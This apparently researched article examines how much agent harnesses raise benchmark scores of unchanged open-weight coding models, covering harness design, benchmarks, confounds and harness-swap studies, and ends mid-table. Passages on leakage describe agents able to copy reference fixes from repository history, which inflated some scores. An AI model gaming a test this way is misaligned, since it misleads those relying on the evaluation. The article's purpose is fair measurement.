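# How much better agent harnesses improve unchanged open-weight models

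## What a harness is and what counts as a gain from it

A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot open a file, run a program or remember its last answer. An AI agent is a language model plus software that makes up for these limits. The software gives the model its instructions, carries out the commands the model writes and feeds back the results, repeating this until the task ends. This software is called the harness, or in many papers the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model paired with a harness. It traces the phrase "harness engineering" to the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto and to OpenAI.

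Some developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, of their models so that anyone can download and run them. Alibaba does this with Qwen models, and Moonshot AI with Kimi models. With these open-weight models, researchers can isolate the effect of the harness by keeping the weights fixed, changing only the harness, and counting how many more tasks the agent solves.

The answer matters because developers cannot withdraw published weights once people have copied them, while the harnesses used with those weights keep changing. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for each of five open-source coding harnesses, and notes that harness code changes much faster than developers retrain models. A test score from the day of release therefore describes the model inside that day's harness. That score remains a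 fair guide to what the weights can do if later harnesses add a point or two, but not if they add twenty.

### One bug fix, turn by turn

Ben Sghaier and colleagues reproduce a short session of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, in which the user's request is about a failing test. The harness adds other text before that request and sends it all to the model as one prompt. The system prompt comes first, giving standing instructions on how to behave, and can run to hundreds of lines. Descriptions of the tools come next, followed by the user's request. Tools are functions that the harness runs when the model calls them. The model uses three in this session: Shell, which runs a command, ReadFile, which shows a file, and Edit, which changes one.

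The model's first reply is only text, including a call to Shell with the command that runs the test. Willison's *How coding agents work* explains that the harness extracts the call from the reply, executes it and puts the output into a new prompt. Here the output shows the test failing. The model's next reply begins "Test confirmed failing. Let me read the relevant files to understand the bug", and calls ReadFile. The harness adds the file's contents to the conversation. The model then calls Edit to change the code and Shell to run the test again. If the test still fails, the model can use the new error message to try again. In this session the loop continues until all tests pass. Many harnesses end the run when a reply contains no tool call.

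The model keeps no memory between turns, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time, with the latest reply and result added at the end. The prompt grows with each turn, and so does the price, because providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). A long run can also outgrow the context window, the amount of text the model can read at one step. Harnesses deal with this by compaction, which means shortening or summarising the older history, and their methods differ a good deal.

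Harnesses also differ in smaller things, such as how the model edits a file. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a bug fix in a 3,093-line file from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The paper's harness shows the model at most 100 numbered lines at a time. The model names lines 404 to 407 and supplies the replacement text, and a syntax checker inspects the result. If the edit had introduced an error that the checker catches, the harness would have discarded the edit, shown the model the error and prompted it to try again. In an ordinary Linux shell, the same model has to make the change with general-purpose text commands and gets no warning when the edit is invalid.

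On a benchmark, an adapter (the code that connects the harness to the benchmark) then collects the changes into a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add, and passes it to the grader. The grader applies the patch to the repository and runs the tests. The score doesn't depend on whether the model's last message claimed success. A faulty adapter can lose a correct patch, and the score is then the same as if the model had failed.

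### The harness as three procedures

Everything the harness did in that session falls under three jobs: it built the context, it executed actions, and it stopped the run. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, turn this into a definition. A harness $h$ is a triple of procedures,

$$h = (C_h, U_h, T_h),$$

which runs a model $m$ on a task $x$. Write $s_t$ for the state at turn $t$: the history so far, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. The run starts from $s_0$. At each turn $C_h$ first turns the state into a context $c_t$, choosing which instructions, tool descriptions and pieces of history the model will read:

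$$c_t = C_h(s_t).$$

The model, whose distribution over possible replies is $\pi_m$, reads that context and produces an action $a_t$:

$$a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t).$$

Then $U_h$ carries out the action in the task's environment, which gives the next state and an observation $o_t$, such as the output of a command:

$$(s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim U_h(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t; x).$$

The harness applies the stopping rule $T_h$ to the state before every turn. It takes another turn if $T_h(s_t) = 0$ and ends the run otherwise. In the Qwen Code session, $C_h$ assembled the system prompt and the growing conversation, $U_h$ ran the test and wrote the edit to disk, and $T_h$ ended the run after the tests passed.

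The model appears in only one of these expressions, where it receives $c_t$ rather than $s_t$, so a file that is on disk but not in the context has no influence on the next action. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes this point. It uses terms from control theory to describe the harness as the controller that closes a feedback loop around the model, and argues that the controller is responsible for recovery from errors over a long run. That last claim is open to doubt, since a better model also makes better use of an error message once the harness delivers it. Either way, the notation separates the model $m$ from the harness $h$, and an experimenter can replace $h$ while leaving $m$ unchanged.

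Other papers divide the harness into more parts. Guo and colleagues count six components, and Zhang and colleagues count seven layers, including logging and permissions. Such lists are useful for describing a product, but the triple is enough for measurement, because a change to the harness can affect the score only through what the model reads, what happens to its actions, or when the run ends.

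### The main harnesses

Academic groups built the early harnesses. SWE-agent came from Princeton in May 2024 and gives the model special commands for searching, viewing and editing files. GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model, solved 18% of a 300-task benchmark with SWE-agent and 11% with a plain shell. Two more harnesses followed in July 2024. One was OpenHands (originally OpenDevin), an open platform that gives the model a sandbox (an isolated machine) with a shell, a Python session and a web browser. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the platform as a running stream of actions and observations.

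The other July release, *Agentless* from the University of Illinois, fits the definition awkwardly. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) set out to show that a model need not choose its own actions, so their program takes it through three fixed phases. The program narrows the search from files to functions to lines, has the model write several candidate patches, then tests them and submits the one that ranks highest. In terms of the triple, $U_h$ follows a script and $T_h$ is the end of the script.

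In 2025 the SWE-agent team built a simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent, which is the standard example of a minimal harness. Its core is about 100 lines of Python. According to the project's own description, *mini-swe-agent*, the model's only tool is bash, the usual Linux command line, and the history is linear, so each step adds to the messages and nothing is removed. The team reasoned that models had become capable enough in a year to do without most of SWE-agent's special commands.

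Companies' coding products are another group of harnesses. *You've Been Doing Harness Engineering All Along* (Kim, 2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Code to February 2025. Its source code is closed, but users can connect it to other models, and the MedicalHarness experiments ran open-weight models in it. OpenCode, an open-source harness from Anomaly, was first released on 14 May 2025. Qwen Code, a modified copy of Google's Gemini CLI that Alibaba built for its Qwen models, followed on 1 August 2025. Some developers reportedly train their models with a particular harness in mind. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for building many kinds of agents, including coding agents. According to the blog post *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), it became widely popular around the start of 2026.

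### The benchmarks

Most of the measurements use one of three benchmarks. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contains 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. Each problem consists of a real bug report or feature request from GitHub and the project's repository as it stood before the developers dealt with it. The agent has to produce a patch. According to the guide CodeSOTA, the patch scores zero unless every test that failed because of the problem now passes and every test that passed before still passes. The tests come from the developer who wrote the original fix, so a sensible repair that departs from what they check also scores zero.

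SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 of these problems, published in August 2024. Human reviewers checked that each problem has a clear description and correct tests, and that it can be solved from the information given. Annotators estimated that an engineer would need less than an hour for 91% of the problems. The SWE-bench team keeps one kind of ranking that compares models by running them all in mini-SWE-agent, and another that accepts any system.

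SWE-bench Pro, from 2025, also gives the agent a repository and a problem description and uses tests to grade the agent's patch, but its problems require longer work. It too has a standard harness for comparing models. Terminal-Bench, now in its second version, covers more than fixing code. Each task gives the agent a written instruction and a container, which is a small isolated Linux system with a command line. The agent may have to repair a broken build or set up a server, and test scripts check the container's final state.

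On all three, the pass rate is the share of tasks the agent solves with one attempt per task. Differences between pass rates are in percentage points ("points").

### What has to stay the same

A harness-only gain is a rise in the pass rate when only the harness has changed. That is easy to say, but a new harness tends to bring other changes with it, and some of them raise scores very effectively. A fair comparison holds at least these things constant:

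- The weights. Both runs need the same checkpoint (the same saved copy of the parameters), and preferably the same serving software. Ben Sghaier and colleagues hosted the model on their own server to exclude silent updates. Someone who rents a closed model over the internet cannot be sure of that, which is a good reason to do this research on open-weight models.
- The tasks, with their environments and the grading script. Even a correct patch can fail in a broken environment. Ben Sghaier and colleagues dropped eight tasks from SWE-bench Verified because the environments failed with the reference solution installed.
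- The number of attempts at each task.
- The budget of time and tokens, and the size of the context window. Researchers cap runs in different ways: Yang and colleagues at $4 per task, Zhang and colleagues at 50 steps, the MedicalHarness team at one hour. These caps are not interchangeable. A limit on steps favours a harness that packs a lot into each step, while a limit on time punishes one that makes many slow calls.
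- Network access. The projects behind SWE-bench are public and their developers have long since fixed these bugs, so an agent with a browser may be able to look the answer up. The name for this is leakage, and it also happens offline when the repository's later history is still on the disk.
- Help from other models. The mini-SWE-agent team reports that switching at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 during a run improves results. Neither model's weights change, but the score no longer belongs to either of them. In the MedicalHarness study, extra calls such as those that summarise old history go to the same model and count against the same budget.

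Researchers disagree about where the harness ends. Zhang and colleagues want stopping rules and API parameters (the settings sent with each call to the model) held constant. The MedicalHarness comparison runs each harness as released and treats its stopping rules and sampling settings as part of it. The two positions on stopping are easy to reconcile if the experiment sets the same outer limit for every harness and anything a harness does within that limit, including giving up early, counts as part of the harness.

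Sampling settings are harder to classify. The main one is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent set it to zero where the model allowed this. Version 2 leaves it unset and also changes how the model issues commands, and the SWE-bench team warns that scores from the two versions are not necessarily comparable. A gain from temperature alone would benefit the user but would be little evidence of better harness design. A report should at least state the temperature setting. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) goes further and calls for every benchmark result to identify the harness configuration along with the model.

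Extra attempts are the easiest item to overlook because they can happen inside the harness, where no leaderboard counts them. Suppose a model with fixed weights is tested on a benchmark of 100 tasks. In a plain harness, it always solves 30 of the tasks, never solves another 30, and solves each of the remaining 40 on half of its attempts. With one attempt per task, its expected pass rate is 30 + 20 = 50%.

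Now somebody wraps the same harness in a script that makes three independent attempts at every task and then submits one of the three patches. For each of the 40 uncertain tasks, the chance that at least one patch is right is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{7}{8},$$

which puts 35 of them within reach. A perfect selector would bring the pass rate to 65%. Suppose a more ordinary one, which picks a right patch four times out of five when the three are a mixture of right and wrong. All three are right with probability 1/8 and mixed with probability 6/8, so an uncertain task now succeeds with probability 1/8 + 6/8 × 4/5 = 0.725. That makes 29 of the 40, and a pass rate of 59%.

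The new system scores 9 points higher than the old one and still submits a single patch per task. However, it uses about three times as many tokens, and the agent does no better within any one attempt. The selector is a useful part of the harness, but it needs extra attempts to choose from, and with one attempt each, both systems score 50%. An attempt here means a fresh start on the untouched repository. An agent that reruns the tests and revises its patch within a single run, as in the Qwen Code session, is still on its first attempt.

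The assumption of 40 uncertain tasks is plausible. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on the same tasks, the average score changed little, but results on individual tasks varied considerably between runs, which is when repeated attempts help. Agentless uses this variation by sampling several patches and submitting one, so its lead over a harness that makes a single run comes partly from better design and partly from more attempts. The open SWE-bench Verified ranking also mixes the two effects, since it lists simple loops alongside systems that run the model several times and review the results.

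## Published scores: one open model, several results

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and reported a pass rate of 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench team ran the same weights in mini-SWE-agent for its own ranking and got 26%.

OpenAI's 62.4% comes from a chart in the model card. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) points out that OpenAI disclosed few details of the harness beyond a container tool, so even the step limit is unknown. The score is presumably for high reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The chart shows it next to 60.7% for gpt-oss-20b, which is the score OpenAI published for that model at high effort, compared with 53.2% at medium. The SWE-bench team gave the model only bash. If the team's entry dates from a 1.x release of mini-SWE-agent, the model also ran at temperature 0, whereas OpenAI recommends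 1.

Mavrin found 860 calls to apply_patch in the published logs for gpt-oss-120b, although the harness did not define this file-editing tool. OpenAI had evidently trained the model with it. To find other tools from the model's training, Mavrin prompted it without any tool definitions and recorded which tools it called. Most of the roughly 170 tool names it mentioned in text were made up, but a few appeared repeatedly in actual tool calls, including tools for listing a directory and searching files. The message format was also a problem, because OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format called Harmony, and the usual serving software loses some information when converting it to a more common chat format.

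Mavrin then extended mini-SWE-agent with the missing tools and the native format. In this harness, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% at high effort and 53.3% at medium, both within half a percentage point of OpenAI's figures.

That is good evidence that OpenAI's scores are real, but weaker evidence about the 36-point gap, because Mavrin reran the small model and the 26% is the large model's score. In the high-effort run, Mavrin also restarted tasks that overflowed the context window, which gave the model extra attempts, but the medium-effort run had no such restarts and matches just as well. Some of the gap may come from reasoning effort. On SWE-rebench, a different benchmark, high effort nearly doubled the pass rate of gpt-oss-120b. The minimal-harness score also varies. Vals AI (2026) got 33.6% in its archived *SWE-bench Verified* ranking, using mini-SWE-agent with each provider's default settings.

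Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, has a smaller gap between its published scores. Mistral's model card lists 68.0% in the company's own harness, while the SWE-bench ranking lists 56.4%. Mavrin cites both numbers but does not investigate the cause of the difference.

The gaps are smaller for two newer models. Qwen's model card lists 77.2% for Qwen3.6-27B, while Vals AI measured 70.0% in mini-SWE-agent. MiniMax reported 80.5% for MiniMax-M3, while Vals AI measured 75.0%. *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM* (Sukhareva, 2026) reports that MiniMax's figure is an average of four runs in Claude Code on the company's own infrastructure. It also describes a case from Qwen's issue tracker, in which a developer tried to reproduce a published 53.5% on SWE-bench Pro. The developer got about 28% with a bash-only agent, then 50.7% after adding a tool that replaces text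 in files.

Outsiders can usually match the developers' published scores. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 38 open and closed models in one open-source harness, with small adjustments for each model family, and matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 cases. Qwen3.6-27B averaged 76.2% over five runs, and the related Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 72.9% against a published 73.4%. The harness is simple, and its main refinement is to tell the model exactly what each command or edit did. For these two models, the developer's score therefore seems to reflect how the weights perform in a decent harness, and the bash-only score understates that performance for Qwen3.6-27B.

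### Which gaps exceed chance

A benchmark is a sample of tasks, and a model that solves 70% of one sample might solve 68% or 72% of another. If $p$ is the pass rate and $n$ the number of tasks, the standard error of a single score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error for Mavrin's 60.4% on 500 tasks is 2.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 56.1% to 64.7%. Mavrin estimated the interval by resampling the run's results at random a thousand times, and got 56.2% to 64.8%.

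A gap between two scores contains the error of both. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2},$$

and the gap has to exceed 1.96 times this value before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With two scores near 70%, that means 5.7 points.

| Model | Developer's score | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gap in points | Gap needed |
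|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.4% | 26.0% (SWE-bench team) | 36.4 | 5.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.4% | 33.6% (Vals AI) | 28.8 | 5.9 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 68.0% | 56.4% (SWE-bench team) | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.2% | 70.0% (Vals AI) | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 80.5% | 75.0% (Vals AI) | 5.5 | 5.1 |

All of these gaps pass the test, though MiniMax-M3's only just does. But Guo and colleagues list DeepSeek V3.2 at 70.0% with mini-SWE-agent, while Vals AI lists it at 67.6%, a difference that chance alone could explain. On smaller benchmarks, a gap has to be larger to pass. Sukhareva reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the company's own harness and 85.0% in one run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The benchmark has around 90 tasks, so the two scores differ by about three tasks.

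The calculation is also a little too strict, because both harnesses face the same 500 tasks and an unusually easy set would raise both scores. Somebody with the task-by-task results can do better by looking only at the tasks where the two runs disagree. If the new harness alone solves $b$ tasks and the old one alone solves $c$, the standard error of the gap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

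If $b = 40$ and $c = 20$, the gap is 4 points and its standard error is 1.5. The gap exceeds the 95% threshold of 3 points, although it would have failed the cruder test. A ranking that lists only totals omits $b$ and $c$, so its gaps can't be tested this way.

### The 90% report for Qwen3.6-27B

In 2026 a much higher score for Qwen3.6-27B began to circulate. The model was said to have scored 90.0% on SWE-bench Verified inside Claude Code, above the 79.6% published for Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score comes from a post on the model's Hugging Face page by mrguo6221, an independent researcher in Jinan, China, who ran Alibaba's official FP8 copy of the weights (stored at 8 bits per number to save memory) on twelve modified gaming graphics cards.

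The headline score is 450 of 500 tasks, or 440 (88.0%) without retries or repairs. Six of the additional ten came from rerunning 13 tasks that had crashed, and the other four are Requests library tasks that mrguo6221 regraded with access to a live website the tests depend on. These adjustments are modest, and mrguo6221 discloses them in the post.

The larger difficulty is a closed-source program of about 47,000 lines that runs between Claude Code and the model. The post calls it a protocol-translation proxy. Because it handles every prompt and reply, it could repair malformed tool calls, rewrite instructions or call the model additional times, and those additional calls might count as extra attempts under the definitions used here.

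Other measurements of the same model make the proxy look important:

| Tester | Harness | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| mrguo6221 | Claude Code with proxy | 90.0% |
| mrguo6221 | Qwen Code with proxy | 87.4% |
| Qwen | developer's set-up | 77.2% |
| Gupta and colleagues | their own simple harness | 76.2% |
| Vals AI | mini-SWE-agent | 70.0% |
| mrguo6221 | mini-SWE-agent | 67.8% |

Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3* also tested an FP8 copy of Qwen3.6-27B in Claude Code, where it scored 69.4%. The model got the same score in Pi, an open-source coding harness, and 64.2% in OpenCode. So Claude Code by itself does not appear to produce a score near 90%. The extra 20 points must come from the proxy, the settings, or something else about the run.

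Leakage is one possible explanation, because the post does not state whether the agent had network access or whether the repositories still contained their later history. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI (2026) gives the agent no network access and deletes all history after the original issue. Gupta and colleagues found that later history left in the public SWE-bench Pro containers had inflated some scores.

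mrguo6221 offers the Qwen Code result as an answer to suspicions of cheating, on the grounds that the score barely changes when another harness replaces Claude Code. But both runs used the same proxy, so the swap cannot reveal what the proxy contributes. Nor would it expose leakage, if both harnesses had the same access to the answers. The patches and grading reports are public, and mrguo6221 has offered the source code to SWE-bench's reviewers under conditions. An independent run with the network off would settle more than either. For now the score is an interesting lead, and a poor basis for estimating what a harness can add to a 27-billion-parameter model.

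### What else differs between published scores

Even when the gap between a model's published scores is too large to be chance, it may not come entirely from the harness. The people who publish these scores mostly want to show what a model can do or to rank models, so they have little reason to hold everything except the harness constant.

Developers test models with different budgets for turns, time and memory. Some state theirs. *Qwen3's Agentic Advance* reports that Alibaba's 67% for Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenHands with 100 turns. Gupta and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench with and without its official time and memory limits, and found that removing them raised pass rates by roughly 5–10%. They also note that Qwen publishes scores without these limits, while other providers keep to them. So when Sukhareva observes that Qwen3.6-27B drew level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on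 Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 59.3% and 59.1%, the two scores come from runs under different limits.

Harnesses can also use very different numbers of tokens within the same limits. In Red Hat's runs, gpt-oss-120b used about 1.7 million tokens per task in Claude Code and scored 37.6%. In Pi it used 0.18 million and scored 23.4%. Using more tokens doesn't always raise the score, since Qwen3.6-27B used nearly twice as many in Claude Code as in Pi and scored exactly the same in both. From the scores alone, a reader can't tell whether a harness is better or just uses more tokens.

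Differences in the number of attempts also make a harness's effect harder to isolate. In an often-quoted example from 2024, GPT-4o, a closed model, scored 23.2% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless, but some of that 15.6-point gap comes from the extra attempts Agentless makes. The model and both harnesses are also long out of date, so the gap is weak evidence of what a harness adds today.

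Scores for the same model sometimes come from slightly different weights, because many testers run compressed copies, which need less memory but may lose some ability. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* reports 42.7% for a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B in Pi. The developer reports 59.3% for the full-precision model in Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team's own harness. To tell how much of the 16.6-point gap comes from the harness and how much from compression, someone would have to run the 4-bit copy in Terminus 2 or the full-precision model in Pi.

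Developers also choose which result to publish. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* gives the best result from three harnesses for two of Anthropic's models. According to Sukhareva, Moonshot used only its own harness for Kimi K3 and gave competitors their best score across harnesses. This is generous to the competitors, but it makes the scores awkward to reuse. Picking the highest of three results raises a score even when the harnesses are equally good. If the run-to-run errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected increase is about 0.85 of their standard deviation. A developer who tries several harnesses on its own model and publishes the best result raises its score in the same way, and readers may never learn of the other runs.

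Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified set-up on 12 February 2026, re-evaluated key models and reported that performance had improved "significantly". It gave no figure for the gain, and a figure would not have isolated the harness's effect, because Epoch changed the test environments and token limits in the same release. Its current harness is still a simple loop, but it gives the model two editing tools besides bash. One is an apply_patch tool in OpenAI's style, the kind that gpt-oss-120b had called 860 times without success.

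## Swapping whole harnesses on a fixed model

Published scores for the same model usually come from setups that differ in more than the harness. In a harness swap, one team replaces the entire harness but keeps the model, tasks and outer limits the same, so any gap in scores comes from the harness or from chance. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026. Swapping the harness barely changed the pass rate for some models but changed it by 15 percentage points or more for others.

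### Claw-SWE-Bench

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared seven general-purpose harnesses in the style of OpenClaw. The benchmark has 350 GitHub issues in eight programming languages, 300 from a multilingual version of SWE-bench and 50 from SWE-bench Verified. Every harness had the same task prompt, container and one-hour limit per task, and could use the network only to call the model. Each kept its own system prompt, tools, memory and stopping rules. The team ran each of the 21 pairs of model and harness on all 350 tasks three times, for a total of 22,050 attempts, and averaged the three runs.

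| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% |
| Meta-Harness | 65.7% | 45.1% | 74.9% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% |
| Best minus worst | 10.2 points | 24.3 points | 10.2 points |

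Other pages still quote somewhat different figures from an earlier version of the paper.

Of the three models, GLM 5.1 from Z.ai is clearly open-weight. Qwen 3.6-flash is a service that Alibaba hosts. The paper cites the release post of the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for it, so the service probably runs those weights or close relatives. DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 models, but the paper doesn't state whether the weights of V4.1-Flash are also public. The team used all three through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to model providers, and so could not confirm that the weights stayed the same throughout.

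GenericAgent comes last with every model and accounts for much of the spread. Meta-Harness is a version of GenericAgent that an AI model rewrote using feedback from these same 350 tasks, so its scores can't be compared fairly with the others. Without those two harnesses, the spread shrinks to 10.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash, 4.4 for GLM 5.1 and 5.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GenericAgent is also by far the cheapest. With GLM 5.1, a full run cost $86, against $389 for Hermes Agent. But spending doesn't fully explain the ranking, because nanobot cost $525 and solved fewer tasks than Hermes Agent.

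### Delivering the patch

Before comparing harnesses, Zheng and colleagues tested how much the adapter mattered, using GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw. A bare adapter started OpenClaw in the container, gave it the task and left the model to write the patch as text. This is error-prone because a patch must give exact line numbers and copy the surrounding lines exactly, and even a missing newline at the end can make the grader reject it. With the full adapter, the model edited the files through tools, and the benchmark's own software exported the changes from Git.

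The bare adapter scored 19.3%, and 69.1% of its patches failed to apply. The full adapter scored 71.2%, with fewer than 1.5% failing. The pass rate is a product of two shares:

$$\text{pass rate} = (\text{share of patches that apply}) \times (\text{share of those that are correct}).$$

The team reports the pass rate and the failures to apply, so the remaining share follows by division:

| Adapter | Patches that apply | Correct among those | Pass rate |
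|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 30.9% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Full | about 98.5% | about 72.3% | 71.2% |

If the full adapter had improved only delivery, with correctness still at 62.5%, the pass rate would have risen 42 points to 61.5%. Improving correctness first would have added only 3 points, leaving 49 for delivery. So delivery accounts for at least four-fifths of the 52-point gain. This estimate assumes that the patches that applied are typical of the rest. A one-line fix is easier to write out by hand than a long one and probably more often right, so correctness probably contributed somewhat more.

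This gain mostly comes from correcting a measurement problem. Little of it would reach ordinary users, who let the agent edit files directly and don't need a hand-written patch. But anyone who had seen only the 19.3% result would have concluded that GLM 5.1 was poor at fixing bugs.

*What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (Zarzycki, 2026) tested four small open-weight models in five harnesses on 413 GitHub issues. (MoE, or mixture-of-experts, models use only part of their parameters for each token.) Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B solved 94 of 411 comparable tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 49 in SWE-agent. It produced a patch on 345 tasks in mini-SWE-agent but on only 195 in SWE-agent, and the patches were about equally good, with 27.2% and 25.1% correct. At SWE-agent's rate of correctness, 345 patches would have solved 87 tasks, so most of the gap comes from how often a run ended with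 a patch. This difference matters to users because a run that changes nothing leaves their issue unfixed.

### Removing the answers from the repository

Zheng and colleagues also found the reference solutions inside some of their test containers. The software that built the containers had removed later commits from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. An agent could take a pull request number from the task description, find the matching commit on disk and copy the fix.

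The team ran eight models in OpenClaw on the 300 multilingual tasks before and after deleting this history. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, fell by 8.0 points, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. Each figure compares two single runs, and a fall of 2 points is six tasks, which could be chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why none of the eight models scored higher after the deletion. The scores for the seven harnesses come from the cleaned containers. If the history had stayed, a harness that prompted models to look through recent commits might have gained several points without making them better at solving the tasks.

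### Comparisons that find little difference

For capable recent models in well-made harnesses, the choice of harness often matters little. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tests the open-weight models GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on 642 tasks. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six pairwise comparisons between harnesses shows a significant difference, of 1.7 points. But Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two.

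The paper also divides up the variance in whether a run succeeds. The task explains 32% of it, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The harness effect is small, but larger than 0.3% suggests, because single pass-or-fail outcomes are so noisy. The choice between two harnesses with pass rates of 45% and 55% would explain only 1% of the variance.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that no harness improved on mini-SWE-agent for any model. It covers 58 test cases with one attempt each. Seven of its twelve comparisons are compatible with no difference, and the other five favour mini-SWE-agent. The largest loss was 29.3 points, for the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. In Codex, the model more often broke tests that it should have left working.

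Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, Alibaba's extended set of command-line problems. MiniMax M2.5 is open-weight. Vats and Golev used Qwen 3.6 Plus as a hosted service and don't state whether its weights are public, so it is safer to count it as closed. MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% in the Goose harness and 46% in both OpenCode and the OpenHands SDK. The 95% interval for its 8-point gap between Goose and OpenCode runs from 0 to 18 points. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48% in Goose and 50% in the other two. The paper's breakdown of failures includes slightly fewer successes than these pass rates imply, for example 17 instead of 19 for MiniMax M2.5 in Goose.

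The study's better-known result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with Qwen 3.6 Plus (1.15 million against 28,000). The Goose figure is probably too low. With 24 of 50 tasks solved, it comes to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn over 18 turns, and resending the conversation at every turn should take far more than that. Goose supplied only a single total, which probably leaves out most of the resent text. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted all input and output tokens and found a ratio of only 1.3, with 331,000 tokens per task for OpenCode and 249,000 for Goose, though its models and tasks were different.

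Differences between models also tend to exceed differences between harnesses. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,490 tasks from professional work such as engineering and finance. In a follow-up analysis cited in *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two of the benchmark's developers found that scores varied more across models than across harnesses. The strongest pairing in the original paper, the closed model GPT-5.5 in Codex, scored under 10% on the hardest tasks. Most other agents scored close to zero on them, so the choice of harness could make little difference there.

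### Poor fits between model and harness

Yao and colleagues also found the widest gap of any of these studies. Their benchmark has 300 tasks in software and office work. In a typical task, the agent has to clean sales data and write a report. They ran the 274 tasks without images or other media once in each of seven harnesses with ten models. Three of the models are closed versions of GPT-5.6, and the other seven are the open-weight models GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, Kimi K3, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B.

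The main score gives partial credit. Each task has several modules with fixed weights, and the agent earns the weight of every module it completes, or nothing if it breaks a safety rule. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses are 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap is 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. (Many pages still quote a 23.8-point gap from an earlier version of the benchmark with 106 tasks.) The share of tasks with full credit is closer to a pass rate, and on that measure Qwen3.8-27B ranges from 17.2% to 33.2%, a gap of 16 points.

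The transcripts explain part of the failure in Goose. Qwen3.8-27B kept calling tools named read or read_file, which OpenCode offers in some form and Goose does not. Other models read text files through Goose's shell. But Yao and colleagues found these calls on only 33 of 261 tasks. Even if the model had lost a full score on every one of those tasks because of the calls, that would account for only about 13 of the 39 points. In other runs, the model worked out what to do and then kept reconsidering the details without producing any files. Its runs were also much shorter in Goose, with about 8 requests per task compared with 16 in OpenCode.

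Zarzycki's experiment has more such cases, all with open-weight models. The table gives the number of issues solved out of 413:

| Model | Codex | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | DeepSeek Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 61 | 67 | 63 | 102 | 101 |
| Nemotron-Nano-3-30B | 14 | 14 | 89 | 79 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66 | 20 | 2 | 59 | 40 |
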